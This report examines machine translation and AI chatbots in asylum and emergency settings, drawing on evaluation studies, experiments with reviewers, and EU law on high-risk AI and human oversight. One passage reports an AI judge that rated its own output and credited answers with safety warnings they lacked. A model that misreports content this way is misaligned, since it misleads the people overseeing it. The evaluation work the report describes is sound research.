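Every model's answers in the four languages were less accurate, less specific and less empathetic than its answers in English. The gaps in accuracy and tone were largest for Sorani and Pashto. Rebaz, a Sorani linguist, said some Kurdish output was "complete nonsense".

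Some of the most dangerous answers were easy to understand. One Farsi answer advised a political refugee to contact the Iranian embassy. Another told someone with an undocumented child to ask the local authorities about school, which could expose the family to deportation. When an undocumented person described chest pain, night sweats and weight loss, every non-English answer listed herbal remedies, while in English Gemini sometimes refused to list them and recommended a doctor. These findings cannot be turned into a translation error rate, because the herbal list would have been just as dangerous if translated perfectly.

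The study also compared the linguists with an AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which rated the same material. The linguists found differences in tone and empathy between the English and non-English answers in 241 cases. The judge found them in 159, so it missed at least 82 of the linguists' cases, or about a third. The linguists often chose "unsure" when rating fairness, but the judge never did in 655 evaluations. It also sometimes credited an answer with a safety warning that the answer did not contain.

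The model used as the judge was one of the three under test, so it rated some of its own output. It could not search the web, while the linguists could look up laws and organisations. But Taraaz acknowledges that the linguists did not always check these fully, so the dataset's factual ratings are less reliable than the rest. Respond also campaigns for human translators, but other researchers can examine the ratings in the public dataset, which they could not do with the group's asylum cases.

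*Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), a test by government institutes in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, also found that human reviewers disagreed with automated results in several languages, particularly those with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. Automated judges based on newer models did well in the 2026 WMT comparison, so the exact gap Taraaz found is probably out of date. It is still a good reason to have native speakers check a sample before trusting an automatic score in Pashto or Sorani.

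The leading 2026 models would probably give better answers than these three older chatbots, but agencies do not always use the leading models. Open Rights Group identified GPT-4o, one of the three, as the model behind the Home Office's summary tool in 2026.

Taraaz's licence forbids using the dataset to build systems that remove people from asylum interviews. It also bars large AI companies from training on the linguists' ratings. The second restriction protects the linguists from helping to replace themselves, but it also prevents the companies with the most capable models from using the ratings directly to fix the problems the study found.

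### Translation tools for Indigenous asylum seekers

Katy Felkner, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, began working with Jonathan May on a translation tool for K'iche' speakers at the US border (Dawson, 2022). She wanted to give legal aid groups that could not afford an interpreter a rough translation, so they could help people prepare for the credible fear interview. She did not present the tool as a way to translate evidence for a court.

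She had only about 8,000 sentence pairs in K'iche' and Spanish, too few to train a model from scratch. She therefore started with a model that already translated between English and Spanish, so that it would first learn the general task of translation from the larger languages, and then trained it further on the K'iche' and Spanish pairs. She found the approach promising, although K'iche' is not closely related to English or Spanish.

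She also made artificial training sentences in two ways. She used rules from 1970s grammar books to combine dictionary words into correct K'iche', and she replaced nouns in matching Bible verses and adjusted the grammar, so that a sentence about a boy could become one about a doctor. These methods give a model more examples of correct grammar, but they cannot teach it how people talk about gangs, police stations or phone calls unless someone supplies those words.

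Felkner hoped to release a demonstration website in 2023 and, years later, a system that translated speech in both directions. Speech would suit users far better than text because few native K'iche' speakers can read the language. A text tool could still help if a K'iche'-speaking staff member read the output aloud, but that person might be able to interpret the conversation without the tool.

For Meta's broader project, Alastruey and colleagues built models that translate from more than 1,600 languages and into about 1,200. They estimate that the models translate from over 400 of the source languages well enough to be useful. Users can add examples in a language they know, either to train the model further or to give it similar sentences to look up while it translates. The team also suggests connecting the models to Meta's speech recognition for rare languages, which could eventually produce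 the kind of tool Felkner had in mind.

For the rarest languages, however, the team had to test the models on Bible translations, because few other texts exist in so many languages. A good score on that test would be weak evidence that the software could translate a woman's account of why she left her village in Guatemala. Legal aid groups could collect better test sentences with K'iche' and Mam interpreters, who already know which words cause trouble in interviews.

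### The missing test on asylum testimony

None of these tests uses real asylum testimony, and no public translation test appears to. The standard collections contain encyclopedia-style articles, health information and Bible verses, and Taraaz wrote its own questions. The Dari accounts of stress are closer in style to an asylum statement, but they have no English translations to score a model against.

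There is a good reason for the gap, since testimony can identify people whose persecutors are still looking for them. Removing the names may not protect them when the story itself is unusual. Once a test is public, its sentences may also end up in the training data of later models, which can then score well without translating any better.

Governments could run such a test without publishing the testimony. The Home Office has recordings of interviews in the applicants' languages. With consent and strict security, it could pay two independent translators to translate a sample, then compare the output of several tools with those reference translations. For each language, it could publish the number of sentences checked and the number of dates, pronouns, relatives and places that were changed, instead of an average score.

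The sample would have to be fairly large. If translators found no critical errors in 150 Tigrinya sentences, the true rate could still be as high as about 2 in 100, at the 95 per cent confidence level. To show that the rate was below 1 in 1,000, they would need roughly 3,000 sentences without a critical error, and more if errors clustered. About 20 statements of 150 sentences each would reach that total, but the sentences should come from many more than 20 people, because one fluent speaker of the standard dialect could make the software look better than it is.

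## Whether a reviewer who reads only one language can catch errors

At an American emergency centre, software translates text messages sent to 911 in any of 55 languages. The dispatcher sees the original message beside the English but usually can't read it. Court, Downing and Elsner (2026), in *LLMs in the Real World*, describe the service after visits to the centre, which covers a city of about 900,000 people. The sender sees neither the translation nor the language the software detected, and nobody tells them that software is translating. The supplier had given the centre's staff no evaluation data, and no human translator checked the messages, either live or afterwards.

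Two people who help immigrant victims of crime tried the service in their own languages, Arabic and Nepali, with phrases from real text messages. The software was meant only for Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety, which people rarely use in texts, and it handled dialect words and spellings poorly. It recognised Nepali only in the Devanagari script, although the area's Bhutanese-Nepali community texts almost entirely in Latin letters. The Nepali speaker was not sure how to use a Devanagari keyboard. Messages in non-Latin scripts reached the centre only if they were sent from phones on the AT&T network.

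One session with two testers is not enough to estimate an error rate. But the limits on script and dialect come from how the service works, so they would affect many other senders.

An emergency line has some protections that an asylum file lacks. A dispatcher who receives a confusing message can reply at once or ask the sender to phone, and the centre has human interpreters for calls. If the message is still unclear, the dispatcher can send help anyway. An asylum office has far more time to check a translation, but a wrong word can stay in the file for months before an official compares it with an interview, and by then the doubt it raises counts against the applicant.

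### What readers notice in the English

*Toward Machine Translation Literacy* reports an experiment with 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington. They read short messages, each with an English translation, from a fictional Spanish speaker who had lost something in the building, and chose which of two pictures matched the place she described. Two of the four translations contained errors. In one, *Pisé letras y señales de muchos idiomas* ("I stepped on letters and signs in many languages") became "Write letters and signs of many languages", which suggested a wall of handwritten notes instead of a floor covered in lettering.

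Visitors with good Spanish noticed every kind of error. Those with some Spanish noticed clumsy English but not wrong meanings. The 63 who knew no Spanish noticed neither, although English speakers had spotted the clumsy wording when the researchers tested the sentences beforehand. The type of error did not significantly affect how confident people were in their choice of picture.

The researchers concluded that people without Spanish relied on bad translations mainly because they had no way to judge them, not because they were sure the translations were right. The task was short and had no real consequences, so an asylum officer might read more carefully. But the result for people with some Spanish gives reason to worry about officers who learned a little of a language at school and think they can check a translation.

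Some evidence, however, suggests that a reviewer who reads only the translation can catch errors. Picinini and Castilho (2025), in *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, asked four professional translators to mark errors in machine translations from English into Brazilian Portuguese. The translators first saw only the Portuguese and, a week later, both languages. Picinini and Castilho classed 325 of 333 errors, about 98 per cent, as detectable from the Portuguese alone. Having the whole document helped. In a review of the Great Wall of China, for example, the software used three different Portuguese words for "wall", two of them wrong.

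This is a good argument for giving reviewers full statements instead of extracts, but it does not show that an asylum officer would find 98 per cent of errors. These translators knew English well and could guess which English phrase had produced an odd piece of Portuguese. Even so, they disagreed widely when they read the same 41 sentences without the English, with one marking 6 errors and another 46.

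The eight undetectable errors also resemble the ones that do the most harm in asylum files. A "steep" mountain ridge became "incredible", and a sentence telling customers they needed an account to bid in an auction disappeared. Both translations still read naturally, as "We hid in the orchard until morning" does. As software improves and obvious mistakes become rarer, errors of this kind may make up a larger share of those that remain.

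### The 2023 experiment with physicians

Two kinds of software are meant to help people who cannot read both the original and the translation. Quality estimation predicts how good a translation is without comparing it to a human translation. Back-translation turns the translation back into the source language, so that someone who reads that language can compare the result with the original.

Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, tested both aids on 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. The physicians read 28 sentences from real emergency department discharge instructions, along with Google Translate's Chinese versions. For each sentence, they decided whether to give the translation to a patient who read only Chinese, and rated their confidence. They first did this without help. Then 30 of them did it again with a quality estimate,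 shown as one of three labels, and the other 35 with a back-translation.

Three bilingual physicians had already judged 13 of the 28 translations inadequate and rated nine as posing at least a moderate clinical risk. The two aids produced quite different results on individual sentences.

| English sentence | Risk from the Chinese version | Right decision with back-translation | Right decision with quality estimation |
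|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy diagnosis and three drugs | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| "The orthopedic surgeons drained your knee" | High | 91% | 37% |
| Advice to drink fluids | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Advice to avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

Back-translation was much better than quality estimation at exposing dangerous errors. But physicians were also given a score that rewarded confident right answers and penalised confident wrong ones. On this score, the quality estimation group improved from 11.2 to 19.6, while the back-translation group improved only from 7.9 to 8.6, because quality estimation helped physicians approve good translations and those who saw back-translations were less successful with them. However, quality estimation wrongly labelled two of the nine risky translations as consistent in meaning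 with the English.

Both the translation and the scoring software are several years old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. The direction of translation is a more lasting problem, because the physicians could read the source and needed help with the output, whereas an asylum officer can read only the output. Translating an English statement back into Pashto would give the officer a second text they could not read. Back-translation suits an official who wants to send a refusal letter in the applicant's language, or an applicant who wants to know what is in the English statement.

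### Newer aids and what they still miss

The follow-up study *Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) compared four aids for judging translations. The researchers asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish whether Spanish translations of Covid-19 information were safe to share with a neighbour. Each person judged 20 translations, half of which needed a bilingual reviewer, so guessing would give about 50 per cent accuracy.

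| Aid | Right decisions | Changed from right to wrong after seeing the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted errors | 64.7% | 10.0% |
| Written explanation from a language model | 69.3% | 13.3% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% |
| Table of questions and answers | 76.5% | 7.8% |

The aids that let people compare meanings themselves worked better than those that told them what was wrong. The difference between back-translation and the question table was not statistically significant. People using the table still made the wrong decision almost a quarter of the time. In most groups, people were better at recognising good translations than bad ones.

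*AskQE* (2025), by the same researchers, describes how the question method works. A language model lists the facts in the source sentence, and another program removes any that the sentence does not support. A model then writes questions about the remaining facts and answers each one twice, once from the source and once from a back-translation of the output. If the source says to take two tablets and the back-translation says twelve, the question "How many tablets?" gets two different answers, which shows the reader where to look for an error.

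In a simulation using medical translations in which professionals had marked the errors, decisions to accept or reject a translation based on these answers matched the professionals' ratings 76 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the best competing method. The question method was weaker on changes of degree, such as "small" becoming "very small".

Ki and colleagues tested only translation out of English. To help an asylum officer, the software would have to answer the same questions from both the Pashto statement and its English translation. If it read the Pashto correctly this time, its two answers to "Who hid in the orchard?" would differ, which would expose the wrong pronoun. If it repeated its mistake, both answers would be "we" and the table would make the translation look more reliable than it was.

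Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) tested translation into English in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*. They gave 45 people machine translations of French speech. For each sentence, participants could accept the software's English or give up points for a professional translation. A program then used the finished passage to answer a question, and participants lost more points if the answer was wrong.

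People with intermediate or fluent French got better with practice at choosing which sentences needed professional translation. Those with basic French did not, and tended to request more professional translations to be safe. Highlighting suspected errors raised the share of correct answers from 65 to 70 per cent, but it lowered the average score from 47 to 39 because people replaced almost anything highlighted. With a written transcript of the French, 68 per cent of answers were correct and the average score was highest, at 50. Only four to seven people at each language level used each aid, so the finer differences are uncertain.

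It is safer for an asylum office to order too many human translations than too few, since the extra ones cost money but do not put an applicant in danger. The more serious problem is deciding which passages to send to a translator when no one in the office can read the original.

Scores from language models may help with that choice. Metzger (2026), in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, had three models translate 15,493 passages of Pali, the language of early Buddhist scripture. Three stronger models then scored a sample of 3,000 translations without seeing a human translation. The worst-scored tenth contained 82 per cent of the major errors. That figure overstates how well the method works, because the same three models had also decided which errors were major, using a human translation to help them.

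Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, separately labelled 500 translations, many chosen because they were difficult. The 100 with the worst scores contained 67 of the 91 major errors. When models of about the same strength as the translators did the scoring, the worst 100 contained only 51. An office that already translates with the best available model would have no stronger one to check it. The scores also measure general quality, and *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (2026) notes that such measures have trouble detecting errors that change the facts. The Taraaz results suggest that native speakers would still need to test any AI judge in the applicant's language.

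### Two errors, translated back

The "my boss" and "we" errors from the American cases show when a back-translation can help the applicant.

In the Spanish case, "my boss" would become *mi jefe* again when translated back. The woman would see her own words and approve them, even though the English refers to her employer, not her father.

In the Pashto case, translating "We hid in the orchard until morning" back into Pashto should produce the word for "we", so the mistake would still be visible. The woman could spot it if somebody showed her the text and she could read it. Someone who cannot read, like Carlos, would need to hear it.

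Either back-translation helps the officer only indirectly, and only if the applicant sees or hears it before the decision and has a way to correct the English.

If a human interpreter read the English statement back to the woman in Spanish, she would not have to read it herself and would probably notice the wrong pronoun. But she might not notice that "my boss" should be "my father", because the interpreter could reasonably translate "my boss" as *mi jefe*. Asking her "Who is this man to you?" or "What work did you do for him?" would work better, because she would probably explain that he was her father. A read-back should therefore include questions about the people and events on which the claim depends, and the applicant should answer in their own words.

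### Automation bias and the case against oversight rules

Even a reviewer who can read both languages may not check the translation against the original. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's output and check it too little. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 flight study by Skitka and colleagues, in which people followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when the automation was present. It also warns that people who have to approve a large number of decisions end up rubber-stamping them.

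According to *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026), the danger is greatest when people are short of time, the task is demanding and the system seems authoritative. The first two conditions are common in asylum work. Leaving the final decision to a person does not remove the system's influence. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) summarises research in which algorithmic advice changed how people weighed evidence.

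With more time or better habits, a bilingual officer could overcome automation bias and check a translation properly. An officer who knows no Pashto would still be unable to find the wrong word, though training them to be sceptical may lead to more requests for a translator.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, reviews the broader evidence on how people work with algorithms. He concludes that most of it shows people cannot provide the protection that oversight rules promise. He also argues that the rules do harm, because they create a false sense of security about flawed tools and reduce the pressure on the vendors and policymakers responsible for them. *Humanwashing* (2026) quotes his warning that such policies "create a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms".

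In a possible example from the American immigration agencies, the Department of Homeland Security decided that some tools for translating emails and phone contents did not affect people's rights, partly because a human reviews the output. If that reviewer cannot read the original, the department has lowered the tool's official risk partly on the basis of a review that does not make a wrong translation much easier to find.

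One reply to Green is that agencies can design oversight better. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) starts from four requirements for an effective overseer and examines how interfaces and job design can support them: the power to change what happens, access to the necessary knowledge, self-control and the right intentions. The experiments on translation aids give this reply some support, because back-translation and question tables improved people's decisions. But the improvement was partial, and those participants could read the source text. An officer who can't read Pashto doesn't have the same access to a Pashto statement, however the interface is designed.

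A competent bilingual person can check a translation against its source, but officials have no correct answer to consult when they review many of the predictions that governments ask them to supervise, such as whether someone will commit another crime. Green's argument is therefore strongest against rules that count any human reader as a safeguard, and weaker against a rule that requires someone who knows both languages.

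Removing the human reader would not help applicants either. An attentive English speaker could have questioned "beautiful horizon" as the name of Carlos's home city. Such checks are useful as long as the agency does not treat them as proof that the rest of the translation is right.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests matching the amount of review to the stakes, with a person approving individual decisions that involve large sums or vulnerable people. Asylum applicants are vulnerable, so a person would approve each decision under this approach, but the agency would still need to test whether its reviewers catch translation errors. It could add known mistakes to translated practice statements and compare what bilingual reviewers find with what reviewers who read only one language find.

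### What each remedy catches and costs

Court and colleagues recommend showing both the sender and the dispatcher the translation and the language the software has detected. Senders may know enough English to notice a mistake, and they are more likely to know some English than dispatchers are to know Nepali. Displaying this information would cost little and would also help some asylum applicants, but those who know no English need other checks. They also want professional interpreters to monitor such systems. They argue that proper oversight costs little compared with the harm it prevents, but do not say how much it would cost.

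The two errors are a useful test for the main remedies.

| Remedy | "I" became "we" | "Father" became "boss" | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original text or recording | Not caught, but a translator can prove it later | Same | Secure storage |
| Read the English back to the applicant in their language | Probably caught | Possibly missed, unless someone asks who the man is | Interpreter's time for each statement |
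| Compare a second, independent machine translation | Caught if only one program made the mistake | Missed if both chose the common meaning | Staff time spent on harmless differences |
| Commission a second human translation | Probably caught | Probably caught if the translator has the full statement | Translator's fee for every page |
| Have a bilingual person check a random sample | Caught only if the sentence is in the sample | Same | Translator's fee for part of the material |

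Keeping the original-language statement is the cheapest measure, and most of the others depend on it. It helps before the decision only if someone consults it. A recording matters most for applicants who dictated their statements, because a transcript made by the translation software may already contain errors.

Reading a statement back takes more time, but the amount is predictable. A 3,000-word statement (150 sentences of 20 words each) would take 25 minutes to read at 120 words a minute, plus time for questions and corrections. The interpreter should not be the person who produced or checked the English, because that person might remember what the applicant meant and say that instead of what is on the page.

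A second machine translation has an advantage over back-translation because the officer can read both versions. "I hid" in one and "We hid" in the other would be an obvious reason to call a translator. How much protection this gives depends on how often the programs make the same mistake. If the first makes a critical error in a share *p* of sentences, and the second repeats a share *r* of those errors, the share that the comparison cannot reveal is

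*p* × *r*

Suppose *p* is 1 in 100 and *r* is one half. One sentence in 200 would then contain an error that both programs share. If errors occurred independently from sentence to sentence, a 150-sentence statement would have about a 53 per cent chance of containing at least one hidden error, while the first translation would have a 78 per cent chance of containing a critical error of any kind. These numbers are illustrative and assume that the officer notices every important difference. Programs trained on similar text may share more than half their errors, particularly in a neglected dialect.

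The comparison also produces many false alarms, because two good translations rarely use the same words. Metzger ranked the Pali translations by how far each differed from two other models' versions. Reviewing the top fifth would have found an estimated 41 per cent of the major errors, but about four in five of those translations contained no error at all. An asylum office could reduce the work by comparing only people, dates, places, numbers and the order of events, but it would miss errors elsewhere.

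Bilingual sampling, like the Home Office's checks on its AI summaries, can measure how often a tool fails but protects few individual applicants. Sampling within each file has a similar weakness. If one sentence in a 150-sentence file contains a critical error, a translator who checks 15 sentences at random has a one in ten chance of finding it.

The same translator could do far more good by checking the sentences that an officer plans to hold against the applicant. A refusal may rest on half a dozen supposed contradictions, and comparing those passages with the original would take much less time than retranslating the file. In the Afghan case, this check would have led the translator to the word "we", because the judge relied on that discrepancy. The translator would also need the surrounding text, since a single sentence containing *mi jefe* might not show that the man was the woman's father.

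This check must also cover what the applicant appears not to have said. If the software drops a sentence, the officer has no English passage to send to the translator. So if an officer refuses a claim on the ground that the applicant failed to explain a delay, the translator should search the whole original for the explanation.

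## European rules on explanation and human review across languages

Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, software that looks for contradictions in an asylum seeker's account is high-risk and has to meet strict requirements. Software that translates the account may avoid those requirements through an exemption for preparatory tasks, even though a translation error can create a contradiction.

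The Act classifies AI systems mainly by their intended purpose. Point 7(c) of Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, covers systems that help public authorities examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits. Under Article 6(3), a developer can exempt a listed system if it performs only a preparatory task. Recital 53 in the Act's explanatory introduction gives the "translation of initial documents" as an example (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 53 Supplementing human activity and pattern recognition*). The Act does not define "initial documents".

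The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would extend the exemption to software that transcribes asylum interviews, translates the transcripts or produces neutral summaries. A tool would lose the exemption if it added information that was not in the applicant's statements, assessed credibility or linked the statements to the law. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

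This example is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own general rules. The Commission wants the exemption read narrowly, and accepts a task as preparatory only if its possible effect on the later assessment is very low. Output that informs an official must be a general input, such as references to the relevant legal provisions. But for an officer who cannot read Pashto, the translation of a Pashto statement is the main evidence.

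It is also unclear whether a mistranslation counts as introducing something the applicant did not say. The word "we" was not in the Afghan woman's Pashto statement, but no developer would have intended the software to add it. Since classification depends on intended purpose, an ordinary translation error probably would not remove the exemption. The European Commission similarly considers that inaccuracies in software that transcribes court hearings may affect fundamental rights, but that this alone does not make the software high-risk.

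### A certificate, a statement and an interview

The exemption is easier to justify for some translations than for others.

| What the software translates | Under the Commission's draft | On a narrow reading of the Act |
|---|---|---|
| A birth certificate | Exempt | Exempt |
| A persecution statement | Probably exempt | High-risk, unless staff use the translation only to sort documents |
| A live interview | Unclear | High-risk |

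A birth certificate fits the phrase "initial documents" well. It contains a few names, dates and places, which a bilingual clerk can check in minutes. A mistake in a date can still matter. In Afghanistan's solar calendar, 15 Dalwa 1387 is 3 February 2009. The Western year is the Afghan year plus 621 from the Afghan new year in March until the end of December, and plus 622 from January until the next Afghan new year. A program that always added 621 would give February 2008, which in December 2026 would make a 17-year-old appear to be 18. An asylum office should therefore check the date against the original if the applicant's age is in dispute.

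The exemption might not cover a persecution statement, because lawmakers wrote "initial documents" rather than all documents, and the effect of a translated statement is not always small. The Afghan woman reportedly lost her claim over one pronoun. There is still a serious argument for exempting these statements, since a translator does not decide who qualifies for asylum and strict requirements could make translation slower and more expensive.

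The exemption would make sense if the office used software only to find out what each document was about, and the officer based the decision on a human translation of the important ones. A general promise that someone will review the software's output would not be enough, because the European Commission says developers cannot avoid high-risk status simply by requiring human involvement.

Live interpreting fits the exemption least. The Commission describes preparatory tasks as coming before the assessment, but an officer uses the interview to test the applicant's account. The software would also translate the officer's questions, so an error could change what the applicant says next. This happened to BNB17 in Australia when a human interpreter asked him about the wrong period.

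A developer might instead rely on the exemption for narrow procedural tasks, which can take place during an assessment. The Commission says the exemption may cover changes to the format or presentation of data. Turning a scanned page into searchable text is such a change, but a translation that uses the wrong pronoun in an interview changes the evidence.

Two exempt tools can also create a problem when used together. The European Commission would exempt software that highlights word-for-word differences between an applicant's current and previous statements, as long as it does not assess the significance of those differences. If an office used this software on the Afghan woman's translated statement and interview, it would highlight "I" and "we", and the officer might mistake a translation error for a contradiction.

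The Commission would treat tools configured to work together as one system if their joint output materially influenced a decision. A developer selling both functions in one package would therefore struggle to claim the exemption. The outcome is less clear if the office bought the tools separately and an officer copied text from one to the other.

The exemption never covers profiling, which is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, reliability or movements. Plain translation of a certificate, statement or interview uses personal data but does not evaluate the person. Translation software that also labelled an answer "evasive" would be profiling the applicant. Software that detected Ahwazi Arabic only to select the right translation model probably would not be, but it might be if it showed the result to the officer as evidence of the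 applicant's origin.

Point 7(c) applies only to systems intended for public authorities or those acting on their behalf. It would not cover an app that an applicant used on his own initiative to fill out a form, or ChatGPT when a witness such as YR used it to translate a letter.

The developer of a public chatbot may not have designed it for asylum work, but an officer could still paste a statement into it. According to the European Commission, a general-purpose system can count as high-risk if its developer presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising encourages them. An asylum office that gives a general tool a new, high-risk purpose may take on the developer's legal duties.

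### What high-risk status would add, and when

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override a result. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The text of the Act is available in ETO AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies.

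Neither article specifically requires the overseer to know the source language. Regulators could reasonably treat knowledge of both languages as part of the necessary competence. Otherwise, an office might formally meet the requirement by training monolingual reviewers to operate the software.

High-risk status would also help the applicant find out that software was involved. Article 26 requires organisations to tell people when they use an Annex III system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Under Article 86, someone affected by a decision based on such a system can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

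An explanation of this kind could have given the Afghan woman a reason to have her statement checked, but Article 86 does not entitle her to a new decision. It also does not specify the language of the explanation, although one she could not read would hardly be clear or meaningful to her.

The exemption removes these rights and duties, but the developer must still document why the system qualifies and register it in an EU database. Entries for asylum systems go into a non-public section, so an applicant's lawyer cannot look up the translation tool there. Supervisory authorities can investigate the classification and penalize a developer that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

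The high-risk duties would not apply yet even without the exemption. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the July amendment that postponed them for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amendment did not set a new date for Article 86, which is in another chapter. But that article applies only to high-risk systems, so applicants will probably not be able to make much use of it until the classification rules apply in December 2027.

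If a public authority is already using a system when the high-risk rules start, the authority and the system's developer have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless the system's design changes significantly before then. An office that installed translation software in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years without meeting the high-risk requirements.

### Accent software and the SCHUFA ruling

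Some asylum offices also use software to estimate where applicants come from based on how they speak. Germany was the first European country to do so, according to *When Your Voice Becomes Evidence* (Vallorani, 2026), an article on the Refugee Law Initiative's blog. The applicant describes a picture in their native language over a dedicated telephone. The software compares the recording with stored voice samples and gives likely countries of origin, with a percentage for each.

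The German authorities acknowledged a 15 per cent margin of error. They have disclosed that a collection of Levantine Arabic was bought from the University of Pennsylvania, but not where most of the voice samples came from. Linguists do not fully know how people speak in some conflict areas, including parts of Afghanistan, and Vallorani warns that the software may misidentify people from remote areas or minority communities. Applicants may also be unable to tell whether the samples include anyone who speaks as they do.

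The AI Act's classification is much clearer for software that infers a likely country or region of origin from speech. The European Commission lists this as a high-risk use when an authority relies on the result to examine a claim. The software draws a conclusion about the applicant, which the officer may use to decide whether to believe them. Machine translation is supposed to reproduce what the applicant said, so another translator can check it against the original words, but there is no comparable source for checking the percentage likelihood that software assigns to an origin based on an accent.

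The Court of Justice's 2023 ruling on credit scores, *SCHUFA*, may be more useful for challenging accent software than for challenging translation. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored how likely a loan applicant was to repay, and a lender refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only prepared the score and that the lender had made the decision.

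The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise, the person might not get an effective explanation, because the lender might not know how the agency had calculated the score and the agency could say that it had not refused the loan.

An applicant whose statement has been mistranslated can face a similar gap. The officer cannot explain the software's choice of words, and the software company did not refuse the claim. But a credit score evaluates a person, and in the *SCHUFA* case a low score led to refusal almost every time. A translation does not evaluate the applicant, and the officer still has to decide whether the account is credible and whether the person qualifies for asylum.

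The ruling therefore probably doesn't cover ordinary translation. The best case for extending it would be a refusal based entirely on one mistranslated word, but even then an officer would have compared the statements and decided that the difference mattered. Software that translated the statements and then produced a credibility score would be much closer to the credit agency's role.

Accent software already produces a probability about the applicant. If an officer treated a high percentage as conclusive proof of nationality and rejected the claim for that reason, the applicant would have a stronger argument under *SCHUFA*. The argument would be weaker if the officer had also given real weight to documents and detailed answers about the applicant's home area.

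The GDPR right to have inaccurate personal data corrected suits a translation error better. The Afghan woman could have used such a right to ask an authority to change "we" to "I" in its records. The barristers who examined the British Home Office's AI summaries made a similar point about inaccurate data. Correcting the record would not automatically reverse a refusal, but it would help her show what had gone wrong.

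### What the Asylum Procedures Regulation requires

A translation tool that is exempt from the high-risk rules could still be unlawful in an asylum interview, because the asylum office must also follow the EU's Asylum Procedures Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2024/1348* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024) has applied since 12 June 2026.

The regulation requires an interpreter where one is needed for proper communication at the interview. The interview should be in the applicant's preferred language unless they understand another language and can communicate clearly in it. The authority must make a report or transcript and give the applicant a chance to point out mistranslations, misunderstandings and other factual mistakes. To make this possible, it must tell the applicant what the record contains, with an interpreter's help if necessary.

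Under the *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2024/1348* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025), applicants and their legal advisers must also have access to the report or transcript in good time before the decision. This protection is stronger than in Britain, where officers go through the transcript with the applicant only in exceptional circumstances.

Authorities must also audio-record each interview. EMN Belgium (2025), the Belgian branch of a European migration research network, examined how countries were preparing to do this. The recording should preserve the applicant's own words and allow a second interpreter to check them, as happened in the Australian cases.

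These interview rules do not specifically address machine translation. An authority could argue that an app provides the necessary interpreting, but the rules more naturally refer to a person who can deal with misunderstandings as they arise. The rules leave more room for software to translate written evidence. The right to comment on mistranslations concerns the interview record, so it would not guarantee that someone read the translation of a written statement back to the applicant.

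A Belgian case supports a strict approach to interpreting. The EUAA, the EU's asylum agency, reports that an applicant's only language help at the interview was a nephew on the telephone. Belgium's immigration appeals court ruled that the authorities should not have used the accelerated procedure, because the applicant had no official translator. The nephew could at least ask the applicant to clarify. An app that nobody present could check would be hard to defend as an adequate substitute for an official interpreter, although the Belgian ruling was not about software.

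According to DataGuidance's *Garante publishes opinion on draft decree making asylum seeker interview recordings available*, an Italian draft decree called for video recordings of interviews and automatic transcription into Italian. Someone would then read the transcript to the applicant in a language they understood, which would give the applicant a chance to notice if the speech recognition software had changed a date or dropped a sentence. The Italian data protection authority published its opinion on the draft in July 2024.

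If the authority refuses the claim, it must give its reasons in writing. The regulation also requires it to tell the applicant, in a language they understand or are reasonably supposed to understand, about the result and how to challenge it. An applicant can lose some of this protection if the authority wrongly assumes that they understand an official language of their home country. A speaker of Sorani Kurdish from Iraq, for example, may not read Arabic well enough to follow a legal document.

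Applicants also need enough time to get language help before they appeal. In *Y.N. v Slovenia*, an applicant had three days to appeal, including a weekend and a public holiday. According to the EUAA, the Court of Justice found that this left too little time to arrange interpreting and violated the right to an effective remedy. Machine translation could give someone in this position a rough idea of the refusal within minutes.

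### A Swiss refusal in the wrong language

Switzerland is outside the EU, but its Federal Administrative Court has addressed how much of a refusal an applicant needs to understand. Omnilex's *Verfahrenssprache im Asylverfahren* (2021) reproduces extracts from the November 2020 ruling, BVGE 2020 VI/8.

The applicant, a Syrian Kurd, had lived in German-speaking Switzerland for almost three years. He had no lawyer and said that he could read German but understood no French. The authorities had handled his case in German until February 2020, when the State Secretariat for Migration refused him asylum but allowed him to stay temporarily. It wrote the decision in French and translated only the operative part, the short section that states the outcome, into German.

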